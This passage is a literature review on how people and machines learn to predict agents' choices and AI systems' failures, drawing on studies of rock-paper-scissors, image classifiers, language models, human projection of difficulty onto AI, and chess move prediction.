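An agent's choices also depend on how much effort each option takes. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, propose that people, from early childhood, expect others to choose the option with the highest utility, where

utility = reward − cost

An observer can use one action as evidence about both quantities. Someone who climbs to the top shelf for an orange probably likes oranges a lot, while someone who takes one within reach may like them only a little. Turning down something easy to get is better evidence of dislike than turning down something difficult to get.

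In one experiment, five-year-olds watched a puppet take crackers when crackers and cookies were equally far away, and cookies when the cookies were closer. The children inferred that the puppet preferred crackers, even though it had chosen each snack equally often.

This kind of reasoning can improve predictions. Suppose crackers are worth 5 points to the puppet, cookies are worth 3, and each step subtracts 1. The puppet will take the cookies if they are more than two steps closer than the crackers, and the crackers if they are less than two steps farther away than the cookies. An observer who knew these values could predict its choice at almost any distance. An observer who only counted past choices, and had seen one of each, would always forecast a 50% chance of either.

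Children can also infer how hard an action is for someone when they know what that person wants. In another experiment, the cookies were on a low box and the crackers on a high one, and two puppets both took the cookies. The children knew that one puppet preferred crackers and the other liked both equally. Asked which puppet couldn't climb, the children picked the one that preferred crackers, because it had a reason to climb but hadn't. An earlier conference paper with the same title, *The naïve utility calculus*, reports that a model of this joint reasoning matched people's inferences better than simple models that infer only a goal.

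Jara-Ettinger and colleagues present this as a theory of how people expect others to act, which may differ from how they actually do. The difference could be large for a machine. A program with almost no penalty for each step may walk a long way for something it only slightly prefers. An observer who assumes that walking is tiring would then overestimate the preference.

### Finding patterns in rock, paper, scissors

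To predict an opponent's moves in rock, paper, scissors, an observer has to find a pattern in them. Knowing that the opponent wants to win is little help, because each move beats one of the others and loses to the other. Brockbank and Vul (2024), in *Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior*, tested which patterns people could find. *Building Mental Models of Others Over Repeated Interactions* (Brockbank, 2023) describes the experiments in detail.

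In the first, 217 students each played 300 rounds against one of seven programs. The researchers did not tell the students who or what they were playing. Each program followed a fixed rule 90% of the time and made each of the other two moves 5% of the time. A player who knew the rule could therefore win 90% of rounds, while random play would win a third.

One of the simplest programs usually played the move that would beat its own last move, so it cycled through rock, paper and scissors. After a win, a more complicated program usually repeated its last move. After a loss, it usually played the move that would beat its last move, and after a tie, the move that would lose to its last move.

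| What the program's next move depended on | Rounds people won | When people did better than chance |
|---|---|---|
| One player's previous move (four programs) | 59.1–66.5% | For most of the game |
| The program's previous move and the result of the round (two programs) | 41.3% and 39.7% | Only in the last 100 rounds |
| The program's previous two moves and the result of the last round (one program) | 34.1% | Never |

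Even in the last 100 rounds, people playing the two programs in the middle row won reliably only after ties. They may have learned only that part of the rule, or even less. Brockbank points out that a player with a fixed habit would win disproportionately often after ties. Against the program described above, for example, a player who keeps repeating the same move after a tie will alternate between winning and tying as long as the program follows its rule.

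A lack of evidence is a poor explanation for people's failure against the most complicated program. Its rule distinguished nine situations, and people saw each one about 33 times on average over 300 rounds. Someone who knew which situations to distinguish could have learned the rule after seeing each once or twice, because the program's usual move was 18 times as likely as either alternative. A longer game might have helped more against the two programs in the middle row, since people had only just begun to beat them.

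People also have difficulty predicting other people. In an earlier experiment, 58 pairs of people played each other for 300 rounds. Their moves contained both simple and complicated patterns, but the simple ones best explained how some players consistently beat their opponents.

### When the program predicts the player

In Brockbank and Vul's second experiment, the programs counted the player's past moves, predicted the most likely next one and played the move that would beat it, instead of following a fixed pattern. The two simplest programs kept only three counts. One counted how often the player repeated a move, switched to the move that would beat it or switched to the move that would lose to it. The three most complicated programs kept 27 counts, one for each of three possible responses in nine situations. Each of 192 students played 300 rounds against one of the eight programs.

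Seventeen of 21 players beat one of the two simplest programs, and 22 of 26 beat the other. People beat one of the three programs with nine counts and roughly broke even with the other two. All three programs with 27 counts beat people on average. Only 4 of 20 players won at least as many rounds as they lost against one of these, and only 4 of 26 did against another. Counting over 300 rounds was enough for these programs to exploit habits that the players did not manage to change, even without any model of what people want or how they think.

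People probably beat one of the simplest programs by giving it a false pattern to follow. This program counted how players responded to the program's last move. Brockbank simulated 1,000 players who ignored the program's moves and made the same kind of change to their own move every round. About 36% finished 40 to 80 wins ahead, most of the others broke even, and about a tenth lost every round. Real players showed more of this regularity against programs that didn't track it. Because the habit sometimes fails badly, Brockbank argues that real players must have used it selectively. This analysis was exploratory, and a similar simulation did not explain how people beat the other simple program.

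### Why do people miss complicated patterns?

A player might fail because they never think of the right rule, because they think of it but can't confirm it, or because they know it but choose the wrong response. Cross, Brockbank and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition*, used a program called Hypothetical Minds to separate these possibilities. It plays against the same seven opponents with fixed patterns, using the older language model GPT-4o in four steps:

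1. It reads the record of past rounds and writes a description of the strategy the opponent might be using.
2. It uses each of its five best descriptions so far to predict the opponent's next move.
3. It scores the descriptions from −1 to 1. A correct prediction moves a score 30% of the way towards 1, and a wrong one moves it 30% of the way towards −1.
4. It stops looking for new descriptions once one scores above 0.7, and bases its moves on that one until its score falls again.

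The program's results resembled people's against six of the seven opponents. It won 74–77% of rounds against simple patterns, did slightly better than chance when the pattern depended on the last result, and did no better than chance against the most complicated opponent. It matched people less closely when it couldn't score and keep earlier descriptions.

When the researchers described the opponent's strategy to the program, it won more than 80% of rounds against six of the seven opponents. Its main difficulty was therefore generating the right description, not working out how to respond. Generating more descriptions of the same sort did not help, but the program improved when the researchers prompted it to consider kinds of strategy it had not proposed.

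This suggests that people, too, may fail because the right rule never occurs to them. But the evidence comes from a program, and its failures did not always match people's. The program did worse than chance against an opponent that copied the player's last move, which people found easy to beat. With Llama 3 in place of GPT-4o, it beat this opponent but struggled with some of the other simple ones. Its improvement over the course of a game also correlated only modestly with people's (0.38). Giving human players the same hints would test this idea directly.

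People can learn less obvious regularities when they understand what might cause them. In another experiment in Brockbank's thesis, people played a physics game with an artificial partner designed with a faulty model of the task, which biased its suggestions in a consistent direction. People learned to correct for the bias. They could use their understanding of the game to see how the partner might be going wrong, whereas nothing about rock, paper, scissors suggests one pattern over another.

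### Does it matter whether people think the opponent is human?

Brockbank and Vul's players had to form their own opinion of what they were playing against. Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau, in *The Social Bayesian Brain* (2014), tested the effect of this belief. Their participants played repeated games against programs, some of which modelled what the player expected. Participants believed they were playing against each other in one version and gambling, as in a casino, in the other. Against the more sophisticated programs, they won in the first version and lost in the second, although the programs were the same.

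One possible reason is that people who expect a human opponent consider how that opponent might be reacting to them. A gambler has no reason to think a slot machine is reacting to them. The experiment is weaker evidence about what happens when people know they are playing against a program, because the casino story hid the existence of an opponent. Someone who knew the program was trying to predict them might do as well as someone who thought they were playing a person.

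### Learning a policy from a page of examples

Players in these games received feedback after every round, but a program's user may have only a short list of examples of its behaviour. In Lage and colleagues' study, 147 online volunteers saw examples of a program's actions on a single page and predicted nine more. About half studied the program that prescribed drugs, which had learned its policy by reinforcement learning, and the rest studied the program that planned routes across coloured squares.

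The researchers showed some volunteers examples chosen to help an algorithm that infers a goal, and showed others examples chosen to help one that copies from similar situations. The table compares the volunteers' average accuracy with that of the algorithms.

| | Drug program | Route program |
|---|---|---|
| Examples shown to each volunteer | 12 | 24 |
| People, with examples chosen for copying | 45% | 38% |
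| People, with examples chosen for inferring a goal | 33% | 37% |
| Algorithms, with examples chosen for their own method | 67–78% | 78–100% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 20% |

People did better than guessing but much worse than the algorithms. They sometimes looked at the wrong features. Although the instructions said the route program responded only to the colours of the squares, some volunteers thought it was heading for the centre of the screen. Others judged patients by the overall shape of a bar chart of their blood measurements. The researchers had selected the features that the algorithms used.

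The average for the route program includes 20 volunteers who described inferring a goal and scored 66%, and 11 who described copying and scored 27%. The other 42 gave descriptions too vague to classify, and the published averages imply that they also scored about 27%. So only about a quarter of the volunteers seem to have learned much about the program from its 24 moves.

Telling everyone to look for a goal might not raise their accuracy to 66%. The groups were small and were based on what people wrote after finishing the task. Someone who worked out that the program was heading for blue squares could easily have described this as a goal, while someone who looked for a goal and didn't find one might have written something vague. Assigning people to one method or the other would be a better test.

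### Choosing which examples to show

Lage and colleagues describe two approaches to choosing a short list of examples of an agent's behavior. One, from Amir and Amir (2018), selects situations that are important and differ from one another. Methods of this kind measure importance using the total reward the agent expects from each action. For example, a fork is important if one path leads to cheese and the other to a trap, but not if both lead to cheese. Summaries chosen this way helped people assess an agent's capabilities.

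Huang and colleagues (2017) instead model the observer. They assume people infer a reward function from what they see, and they choose the examples that would teach such an observer the most. These examples improved people's ability to anticipate the agent's actions.

The second approach depends on the observer reasoning as the designer expects. Lage and colleagues tested this by simulating observers with two algorithms, one that infers a goal and one that copies actions. They used Brown and Niekum's greedy method to choose demonstrations for the first. For the second, they repeatedly added whichever example would leave the fewest wrong predictions elsewhere. On the coloured grid, when an algorithm received examples chosen for the other, it was right only 11–22% of the time, about the same as guessing.

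The effect on people was smaller and less consistent. With the drug program, where most volunteers copied from similar patients, volunteers were 12 percentage points more accurate with examples chosen for copying than with examples chosen for inferring a goal. With the route program, the choice of examples made no significant difference, even among volunteers who described inferring a goal. No group saw randomly chosen examples, so the study doesn't show how much either kind of selection helps.

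Even well-chosen examples may not be enough for some agents. Lage and colleagues cite a study of robot movements by Dragan and Srinivasa (2014). It found that people can learn to anticipate an agent's actions if they see enough examples, but never learn to anticipate some behaviour fully.

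## How well do people learn where a machine will succeed and fail?

With feedback, people can learn to predict a machine's failures, provided the failures follow a pattern they can notice. Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, using a program that answers questions about photographs. Each worker got one question, such as "Is it raining?" or "How many people are there?", and predicted whether the program would answer it correctly for each of 100 photographs. The first 50 predictions were practice, and some workers learned the result after each one. Nobody got feedback on the last 50, which were the test.

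Always predicting "correct" would have scored 58%. Workers scored 63% without feedback and about 76% with it. Those who got feedback learned, for example, that the program was bad at detailed counting and based the number it gave on the general layout of the scene.

Keeping the question the same made the pattern easier to find. Someone who asks the program varied questions has to learn many patterns, with fewer examples of each. Long experience may make up for this. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also gave two experts a short version without feedback. A researcher who worked on programs of this type scored 80%, and one from another area of computer vision scored 60%, but two people are too few to show that experience made the difference.

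### Do explanations help?

Some workers also saw information from inside the program. One version showed a bar chart of the program's confidence in its top five answers, without naming the answers. Two others showed maps of the parts of the photograph that most influenced the program. None of these significantly improved the workers' predictions, with or without feedback.

The bar chart held little information about when the program would fail. A neural network trained on the same five numbers predicted the program's failures with only 61% accuracy, while a network that received the probabilities of all 1,000 possible answers reached 81%. One type of map was more informative. A network given that map and the question reached 73%, but workers who saw the maps did no better than workers who received only feedback. The experiment divided 280 workers among two kinds of prediction and many combinations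 of feedback and explanation, so it could have missed a small benefit.

Explanations can also mislead. In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (2020), people guessed which wrong label an image classifier had given to a photograph. They were right 73% of the time without a visual interpretation of the classifier's decision and 63% with one. The interpretations did the most harm when the classifier had probably confused similar-looking objects or relied on the background. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried their own task, they also found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that were not there.

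### Simple and consistent failures

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, controlled the pattern of failures. In their game, an AI system called Marvin recommended whether to mark objects on an assembly line as defective. A worker who accepted the recommendation gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. The worker could instead press a button to get the correct answer, for no gain or loss. Accepting therefore made money on average only when Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. The researchers generated the rule for defects at random, so workers could earn money only by learning when Marvin failed.

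In one version, Marvin failed on small circles of any colour. One worker first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. After learning about those, the worker got a red one wrong again before realising that colour didn't matter. Most of this worker's mistakes came before round 45.

An ideal observer could have learned the rule much faster. Suppose each object is red or blue, small or large, and a circle or a square, with all combinations equally common. If the observer knows that Marvin fails on exactly one combination of two properties, there are 12 candidate rules. The observer can cross off the rules that disagree with the results, and on average only the right one remains after about eight rounds. The worker had no such list and had to discover both which properties and which values mattered.

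Workers earned more when Marvin failed on one combination, such as red squares, than when it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles. They generally earned less when the objects had more visible properties, which gave the workers more possible rules to consider.

Learning also depended on how consistently Marvin's failures followed the rule. When Marvin failed on 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted the rule, and never on others, workers' decisions still improved with practice. But when it failed on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of the rest, the share of workers making the best decision stayed close to half.

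The payoffs may partly explain this last result. Marvin was right about 85% of the objects outside the rule, barely above the 80% at which accepting breaks even, so accepting gained workers only 1 cent on average. Telling an 85% success rate from an 80% one at odds of 20 to 1 takes about 360 observations, so workers could have understood roughly where Marvin failed and still not known whether to trust it elsewhere. The researchers hired 25 workers for each version and dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove careless ones, so the results describe people who did comparatively well.

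What people learn about a machine can also become outdated. Bansal and colleagues cite their earlier experiment, in which a more accurate version of an AI system could make the human-machine team perform worse. The new version made mistakes in cases where people had learned to trust the old one.

### Predicting errors on photographs

A real classifier's failures may not fit any rule as simple as "small circles". In *Won't you see my neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022), 149 people predicted whether a classifier would label photographs as baseball. They saw three blocks of 20 photographs and got feedback after each prediction. The classifier labeled 14 photographs correctly in every block, so someone who always trusted it would have scored 14. People who saw only the photographs averaged 12.0, 13.4 and 12.8 correct predictions in the three blocks, so even after 40 rounds of feedback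 they did worse than if they had always trusted the classifier.

Even without practice, people have some idea of how classifiers go wrong. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* used pictures that researchers had generated to fool a classifier into labeling them as familiar objects, such as a bagel or a pinwheel. In the first experiment, 200 people saw 48 of these pictures and chose between the classifier's label and a label taken at random from another picture. Across eight experiments with various kinds of fooling image, people could anticipate the classifier's answers. *When will AI misclassify?* (2023) used unaltered photographs and found that people could predict which ones classifiers would get wrong and what the errors would be.

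These results are compatible with the poor scores in the baseball experiment, because picking the classifier's label out of two is easier than judging whether the classifier will fail. The label is a hint, and someone who would never have thought of a bagel may see the resemblance once they read the word.

### Generalising from one answer

Most users of a language model judge how well it will answer other questions from the few answers they have seen, not from 50 graded examples. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) calls the rule people follow the *human generalization function*. It takes a question, the model's answer and a second question, and returns a person's belief that the model will answer the second question correctly.

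Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly. They then saw its answer to a different question and gave a new estimate. They were not told which model it was. The questions came from 79 tasks covering school and university subjects, professional knowledge and reasoning puzzles.

Most randomly chosen pairs of questions did not change people's minds. For instance, a right answer about a television comedy gives people little reason to revise their opinion of a model's arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that would change people's minds, and used it to choose most of the later questions. They collected 18,972 judgments in all, but because of this selection, a much larger share involved a change than would have with random pairs.

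BERT could also predict which pairs in a separate test set would cause a change. Its AUC was 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a method that knew only whether the first answer was right. People's generalisations therefore follow regular patterns that depend on what the questions are about. BERT predicted that wrong answers change minds more often than right ones (46% compared with 32%). Some of its predictions suggest that difficulty matters too. A right answer to a basic question about colours would do little for people's confidence that the model can answer chemistry questions, but a wrong one would probably lower it.

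#### Can a more capable model be worse to rely on?

Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. If a user gives the first model only arithmetic problems, it gets them all right. If the user sees the second model solve a hard multivariable problem and then gives it equal numbers of arithmetic, single-variable and multivariable problems, it gets a third of them wrong. The second model can do more and gives the user more right answers in total, but it also gives wrong answers the user doesn't expect.

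Vafa and colleagues tested whether this happens with eight language models, including the now-outdated GPT-4. Their score is higher when people are confident in the model's right answers and doubtful of its wrong ones. When both counted equally, GPT-4 had the highest score, 0.569. When doubt about wrong answers counted 99 times as much, as it might for someone who will use a model only if they are 99% sure of it, GPT-4 had the lowest score, 0.379, and Alpaca, a much weaker model, had the highest, 0.392.

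The difference between the models' scores is small. Because wrong answers are weighted so heavily, the score almost equals people's average doubt about the questions a model fails. People would have given Alpaca about a 61% chance of correctly answering the questions it got wrong, and GPT-4 only a percentage point or two more. These beliefs, too, are BERT's estimates rather than anything people stated. The comparison between models is therefore weak evidence that capability makes failures harder to foresee. There is stronger evidence that seeing one answer gave people little warning of any model's failures.

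Seeing a model answer one question could mislead people about how it would do on another, even when the two were very similar. Llama-2-70B correctly worked out a player's position after a series of swaps in a football team. People who saw this became more confident that it could solve another problem of the same kind, but it got that one wrong.

### Projecting human difficulty onto machines

People who expect a model that fails an easy question to fail a hard one are treating it like a person. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this *human projection*, and describe it with two assumptions. The first is that people think of an agent as having a single ability, as in item response theory. The second is that they judge difficulty for the machine partly by difficulty for people:

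perceived difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × machine difficulty

Here λ is the degree of projection, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

The first assumption makes some results much more informative than others. Suppose an agent is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong agent solves 95% of easy tasks and 27% of hard ones, and a weak agent solves 73% and 5%. Failing an easy task is 5.4 times as likely for a weak agent as for a strong one, but failing a hard task is only 1.3 times as likely. Among successes, solving a hard task is more informative than solving an easy one.

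This reasoning works well for people taking a mathematics test. But it leads observers to infer too much from silly-looking mistakes when a machine's failures are unrelated to what humans find difficult.

#### Forecasts about ChatGPT

Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests and defined each problem's human difficulty as the percentage of adults who got it wrong. In August 2023, they gave the same problems to ChatGPT 3.5. It got 82% right, and its results were unrelated to human difficulty.

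Volunteers then solved ten problems each and estimated the chance that another agent had solved them, which was a randomly chosen person for 222 volunteers and ChatGPT for 911. For every 10-point increase in a problem's difficulty for humans, the estimates fell by about 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. Accurate estimates would have fallen by 10 points for a person and shown almost no change for ChatGPT. People therefore gave difficulty too little weight when predicting another person and too much when predicting ChatGPT.

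The shallower slope for ChatGPT may not mean that volunteers projected less. They generally thought ChatGPT was better at mathematics, and a very able agent should do fairly well even on hard problems. Dreyfuss and Raux found that among the tenth of volunteers most optimistic about other people, the slope for people was also shallow, at −0.35.

The average forecast for ChatGPT was 80%, almost exactly right. Forecasts averaged about 90% for the easiest problems and 65% for the hardest, but the true figure was about 82% for both. Even a forecast of 82% would have an expected Brier score of 0.15. Errors as large as those in the average forecasts add less than 0.01 to that score on the easiest problems and about 0.03 on the hardest. However, individual forecasts were more extreme than these averages, and 43% of those about ChatGPT were exactly 100%.

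In the next part of the experiment, volunteers saw how the agent had done on one more problem and then revised a forecast. As the theory predicts, a success on a hard problem raised their confidence in ChatGPT more than a success on an easy one, and a failure on an easy problem lowered it more than a failure on a hard one. Difficulty mattered more after a success, when the change in confidence differed by roughly 13 percentage points between the easiest and hardest problems shown, compared with 5 after a failure.

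#### Sixty decisions with feedback

Projection can affect decisions more than it affects forecasts. If ability is a single quantity, an agent that is better than people at one task must be better at all of them. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that someone who projects completely will never settle on using AI for only one of two kinds of task, even when that is the best choice, because they will extend whatever they learn from the first kind to the second.

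They tested this with a choice between people and an AI system:

| | People's success rate | AI's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems (grade school) | 78% | 66% |
| Hard problems (high school) | 23% | 66% |

Participants assigned 30 problems of each kind, one at a time, to a person or the AI, and saw whether their choice succeeded. They then decided who should solve ten more of each kind. For 59 participants, the AI was called Morgan, had a human-like logo and appeared to type its answers. For the other 58, it was a "black box" without human features.

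| Final decision | Human-like AI | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| AI for both kinds | 34% | 15% |
| AI for hard problems only (best choice) | 55% | 73% |

More than half of the participants made the best choice even with the human-like AI, so complete projection does not describe most people. Using the AI for everything was also only a small mistake, since it would solve about 13.2 of the final 20 problems, compared with 14.4 for the best choice.

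Sixty decisions gave participants little evidence about the easy problems. It takes about 79 observations to tell a success rate of 66% from one of 78% at odds of 20 to 1. Participants had only 30 easy problems, and they learned nothing about the AI from those they gave to a person. On the hard problems, seven observations would have been enough to see that the AI was better than people. Some participants may therefore have used the AI for everything because they lacked evidence, without projecting.

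But both groups had the same opportunities to learn, so a lack of evidence doesn't explain the difference between them. The black box also lowered people's initial expectations of the AI, but the difference remained after Dreyfuss and Raux allowed for this. In an earlier sample of 309 people, the black box also made participants less likely to use the AI for everything, but no more likely to make the best choice. Many of them had apparently misjudged which problems people found hard. The researchers then labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school" for the sample in the table.

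#### Mistakes that no person would make

Dreyfuss and Raux also tested projection outside mathematics, with a chatbot that answers parents' questions. They showed about 900 current or expectant parents real conversations in which the chatbot had misunderstood the question. The answers were equally useless, but some were more reasonable than others. For example, if someone asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install one doesn't help, but advice about brands of baby food is much less reasonable.

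The stranger mistakes reduced parents' confidence in the chatbot by 80% more than the reasonable mistakes did. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who had seen the stranger mistakes chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who had seen the reasonable ones. The chatbot's answers were mostly very useful, so projection led some parents to turn down a good tool.

In a related form of projection, people expect a classifier to label an image as they would. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching* gives the example of a photograph of a barn that a classifier labels as a flagpole. People who see a barn will expect the classifier to label it a barn. If they generally reason this way, they should be good at predicting the classifier's successes and bad at predicting its mistakes.

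### Is human difficulty a bad guide?

Assuming that a machine will find hard what people find hard is a mistake only where human difficulty fails to predict the machine's results. Zhou and colleagues (2024), whom Anthis and colleagues cite, found that human difficulty predicts language models' errors, although the models also failed on some easy questions. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues later used ratings of what each task demands to predict models' results. Those ratings grade knowledge by level of schooling, which also suggests that human difficulty helps predict how models will do.

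The range of difficulty may explain why ChatGPT 3.5's results looked so different. All of Dreyfuss and Raux's problems came from school tests. An adult may fail a high-school problem because they last used the method twenty years ago, but a program trained on textbooks doesn't have that obstacle. ChatGPT 3.5's accuracy might have clearly declined if the problems had ranged from school arithmetic to research mathematics. An observer who judges difficulty by what people find hard may therefore predict a machine's success well when comparing very different tasks, but badly when comparing similar ones.

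Image classifiers also make different mistakes from people. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* compared people's and classifiers' answers on 4,800 images and found different kinds of error even where overall accuracy was similar. Some images that at most one person in six labelled correctly were relatively easy for the classifiers. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, found consistent differences even when a classifier was more accurate than people. A simple method of combining people and the classifier did better than either alone, which would be impossible if they always failed on the same images.

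#### Do errors on easy tasks put people off?

If people expect machines to struggle with the same tasks humans do, they should be especially reluctant to use a tool that fails at easy ones. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 577 American adults. Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. The researchers made it fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then said how much they would pay to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success would earn them 50 cents.

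The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids were about 1 cent lower after errors on simple diagrams than after errors on complex ones, but the difference was not significant.

This is weaker evidence against projection than it may seem. The researchers planned the sample to detect a difference of about 5 cents, which corresponds to a 10-point change in the chance of success. But in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, the difference between failing an easy problem and failing a hard one was only about 5 points. Participants' general expectations of AI, measured by a questionnaire, did fall significantly more after errors on simple diagrams.

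The average bid also does not show whether people learned *where* the tool failed. Someone who noticed that it failed only on simple diagrams could bid little for those and a lot for complex ones, and still average the same as someone who had noticed nothing. Participants had to write the tool's instructions, so their bids also depended on their confidence in themselves. That may be one reason they bid only 27 cents after seeing it succeed nine times out of ten, when a 90% chance of 50 cents is worth 45.

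Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept a strange pattern of failures as long as it is easy to see. In their experiment, a pattern of failing on simple cases was as easy to notice as a pattern of failing on complex ones. They propose repeating the experiment with failures that depend on something less obvious, such as unusual characters in a diagram's labels.

### Teaching people where a model fails

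As models improve, people have fewer failures to learn from. The program that answered questions about photographs failed about 40% of the time, so a worker saw around 20 failures in 50 practice examples. If a model fails 1% of the time, a user has a 61% chance of seeing no failures in 50 tasks. The experiments with ChatGPT 3.5 and GPT-4 used models that people have since replaced, and newer models may not have the same weaknesses. Users could learn a current model's weaknesses sooner if someone who had collected its failures taught them what to look for.

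Grouping examples to make a pattern obvious does not always work. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried this with workers who had to predict the program's exact answers. Some workers practised on groups of 4 to 16 photographs that had all received the same answer, while others practised on single photographs. Those who saw groups got 69% right during practice, compared with 49% for the others. But in the test, which used single photographs, they got only 42% right, compared with 51% for the others. They had learned to look for what several photographs had in common, which they could not do with only one.

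Glasgow and colleagues had more success with examples that people could see while making the prediction. In the second and third blocks of the baseball experiment, some participants saw each photograph alongside the four most similar ones by the classifier's own measurements. In the last block they got 14.3 out of 20 predictions right, which was clearly better than the 12.8 for those who saw only the photograph, but barely better than always trusting the classifier.

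The similar photographs helped people when most of them belonged to the category the classifier would choose, and misled people when most did not. They also affected participants' own accuracy at recognising baseball, which fell from 99% in the first block to about 93% in the other two.

Another approach is to describe the pattern to people in words. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers write "behavior descriptions", which state how an AI system performs on particular groups of cases. In its experiments, these descriptions could make people more accurate when working with an AI system, by helping them spot its failures and by encouraging them to rely on it where it did better than they did.

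A description of where a system fails spares users the hardest part of the task, thinking of the right pattern. In Bansal and colleagues' game, a worker who read "Marvin fails on small circles" at the start would have known what otherwise took about 45 rounds to learn. But developers first have to find such a pattern by testing the system, and check it again after every update.

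## Are human-like agents easier to predict than other learned policies?

Whether a human-like agent is easier to predict depends on how random each agent is and how well its behaviour fits what the observer already expects. A less random agent may fit those expectations less well. Suppose a person walking through mazes takes the shorter route at 80% of forks. A human observer expects people to prefer short routes, so the observer is right about 80% of the time from the first fork, but more watching won't raise that figure. A program in the same mazes turns left whenever it has passed an odd number of side exits, and right otherwise. The human observer may never think of this rule and would then be right only about half the time, so the person is easier for them to predict. A computer that checks 1,000 candidate rules could find the program's rule after about ten forks, if each turn rules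 out half of those remaining. It could then predict every turn, which would make the program easier for it to predict than the person.

Success prediction also depends on how regular the agent's failures are, as with the program that fails only at long division.

### An experiment that changed only the motives

To isolate the effect of human-likeness, an experiment has to keep the task, the observers and the agents' randomness the same. *Adolescents infer latent motives to build generalizable models of others’ behavior* (Vigil-Escalera, van Baar and colleagues, 2026) did this with 127 Dutch participants aged 10 to 20. The participants predicted the choices of four players, all simple programs, in 16 games each. In every game, the player and an opponent each decided whether to share or keep five coins. Each got ten coins if both shared and five if both kept. If only one shared, the payoffs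 varied from game to game. Participants saw all the payoffs, made a prediction and then saw what the player chose.

| Player | Rule | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Shares unless keeping could earn it more than ten coins | 73.7% |
| Risk-averse | Shares unless sharing could leave it with fewer than five coins | 75.3% |
| Inverse greedy | Does the opposite of the greedy player | 41.6% |
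| Inverse risk-averse | Does the opposite of the risk-averse player | 43.4% |

All four players always followed their rules and shared in half of the games. Each rule compared one payoff with one threshold, so the human-like rules were no simpler than the others. An observer who knew the four rules could have identified any player after about three games on average, because two suitably different games are enough to tell the players apart.

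Participants predicted the inverse players less accurately than the 50% expected by chance, so their expectations misled them. When Vigil-Escalera and colleagues asked what each player was doing, many participants found the inverse players strange or thought they had no strategy. For 122 of the 127 participants, a learning model that weighed four human motives matched their predictions better than one that treated every combination of payoffs separately.

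This is strong evidence that familiar motives help people predict an agent, but weaker evidence about learned policies, because the researchers wrote all four rules by hand. The inverse players also acted against their own interests, whereas reinforcement learning usually produces programs that pursue some reward. A trained program could be unlike a person and still be easier to predict than these players.

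### Feeling that one understands people

People may also overestimate how well they understand each other. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, asked people how well they understood the way a person or an algorithm made a certain kind of decision. Participants then explained the process and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell more for human decisions than for algorithmic ones, so they had overestimated their understanding of people more. Bonezzi and colleagues suggest that people project their own way of deciding onto other people more than onto algorithms.

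These ratings measure a feeling rather than accuracy. Someone can correctly predict that a colleague will order tea without knowing why, or have a convincing theory of the colleague's tastes and get the order wrong. The coin-sharing experiment shows that people can be more accurate about human-like agents. But people are not always accurate about other people. When they played rock, paper, scissors against each other, they missed most of the complicated patterns in their opponents' moves, and Dreyfuss and Raux's volunteers didn't account enough for difficulty when predicting others.

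### How well can a machine predict chess players?

Chess provides unusually detailed evidence about machine observers, because websites have recorded billions of moves by players of known strength. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a set of nine neural networks that predict human moves. Each network learned from 12 million games between players of similar strength. The test of these networks left out opening moves, which many players memorise, and moves made in a hurry.

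Each Maia network predicted the player's actual move 51–53% of the time at the level of play that suited it best. Two leading chess programs that look for the best move instead of the most likely one, Stockfish and Leela, matched people's moves at most 41% and 46% of the time, respectively. Even the weakest versions of Stockfish matched strong players more often than weak ones, so weakening it did not make it play like a weak person. Looking ahead, which makes chess programs stronger, made Maia 5 to 10 percentage points worse at predicting people.

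The same study compared the programs' choices in identical positions, which shows how well a network trained only on human games predicts other programs. The table gives the results for the version of Maia trained on the strongest players.

| Whose moves | Share that Maia matched |
|---|---|
| People of the level it trained on | 53% |
| Strongest version of Leela | 63% |
| Weakest version of Leela | 28% |
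| Strongest version of Stockfish | 46% |

Leela learned by playing against itself, and its versions come from different stages of training. Maia predicted the strongest version more accurately than it predicted human players, whose games it was trained on. It was much less accurate on the weakest version, which played almost at random. Maia may have done well on the strongest version partly because its design is a modified version of Leela's. The figures for programs also come from games at all nine levels, and Maia's accuracy on people fell to 46% at the lowest level. Still, the results show that a learned policy can be either more or less predictable than a person to the same observer. An observer with a copy of Leela or Stockfish could also run it to find its next move, which is impossible with a person.

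Predictions of human moves have improved slowly since then. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that its largest model, Maia-3, predicts 57.1% of moves on a test where the original Maia predicts 51.6%. A version about one-sixteenth the size predicts 55.4%, so the extra size added 1.7 percentage points.

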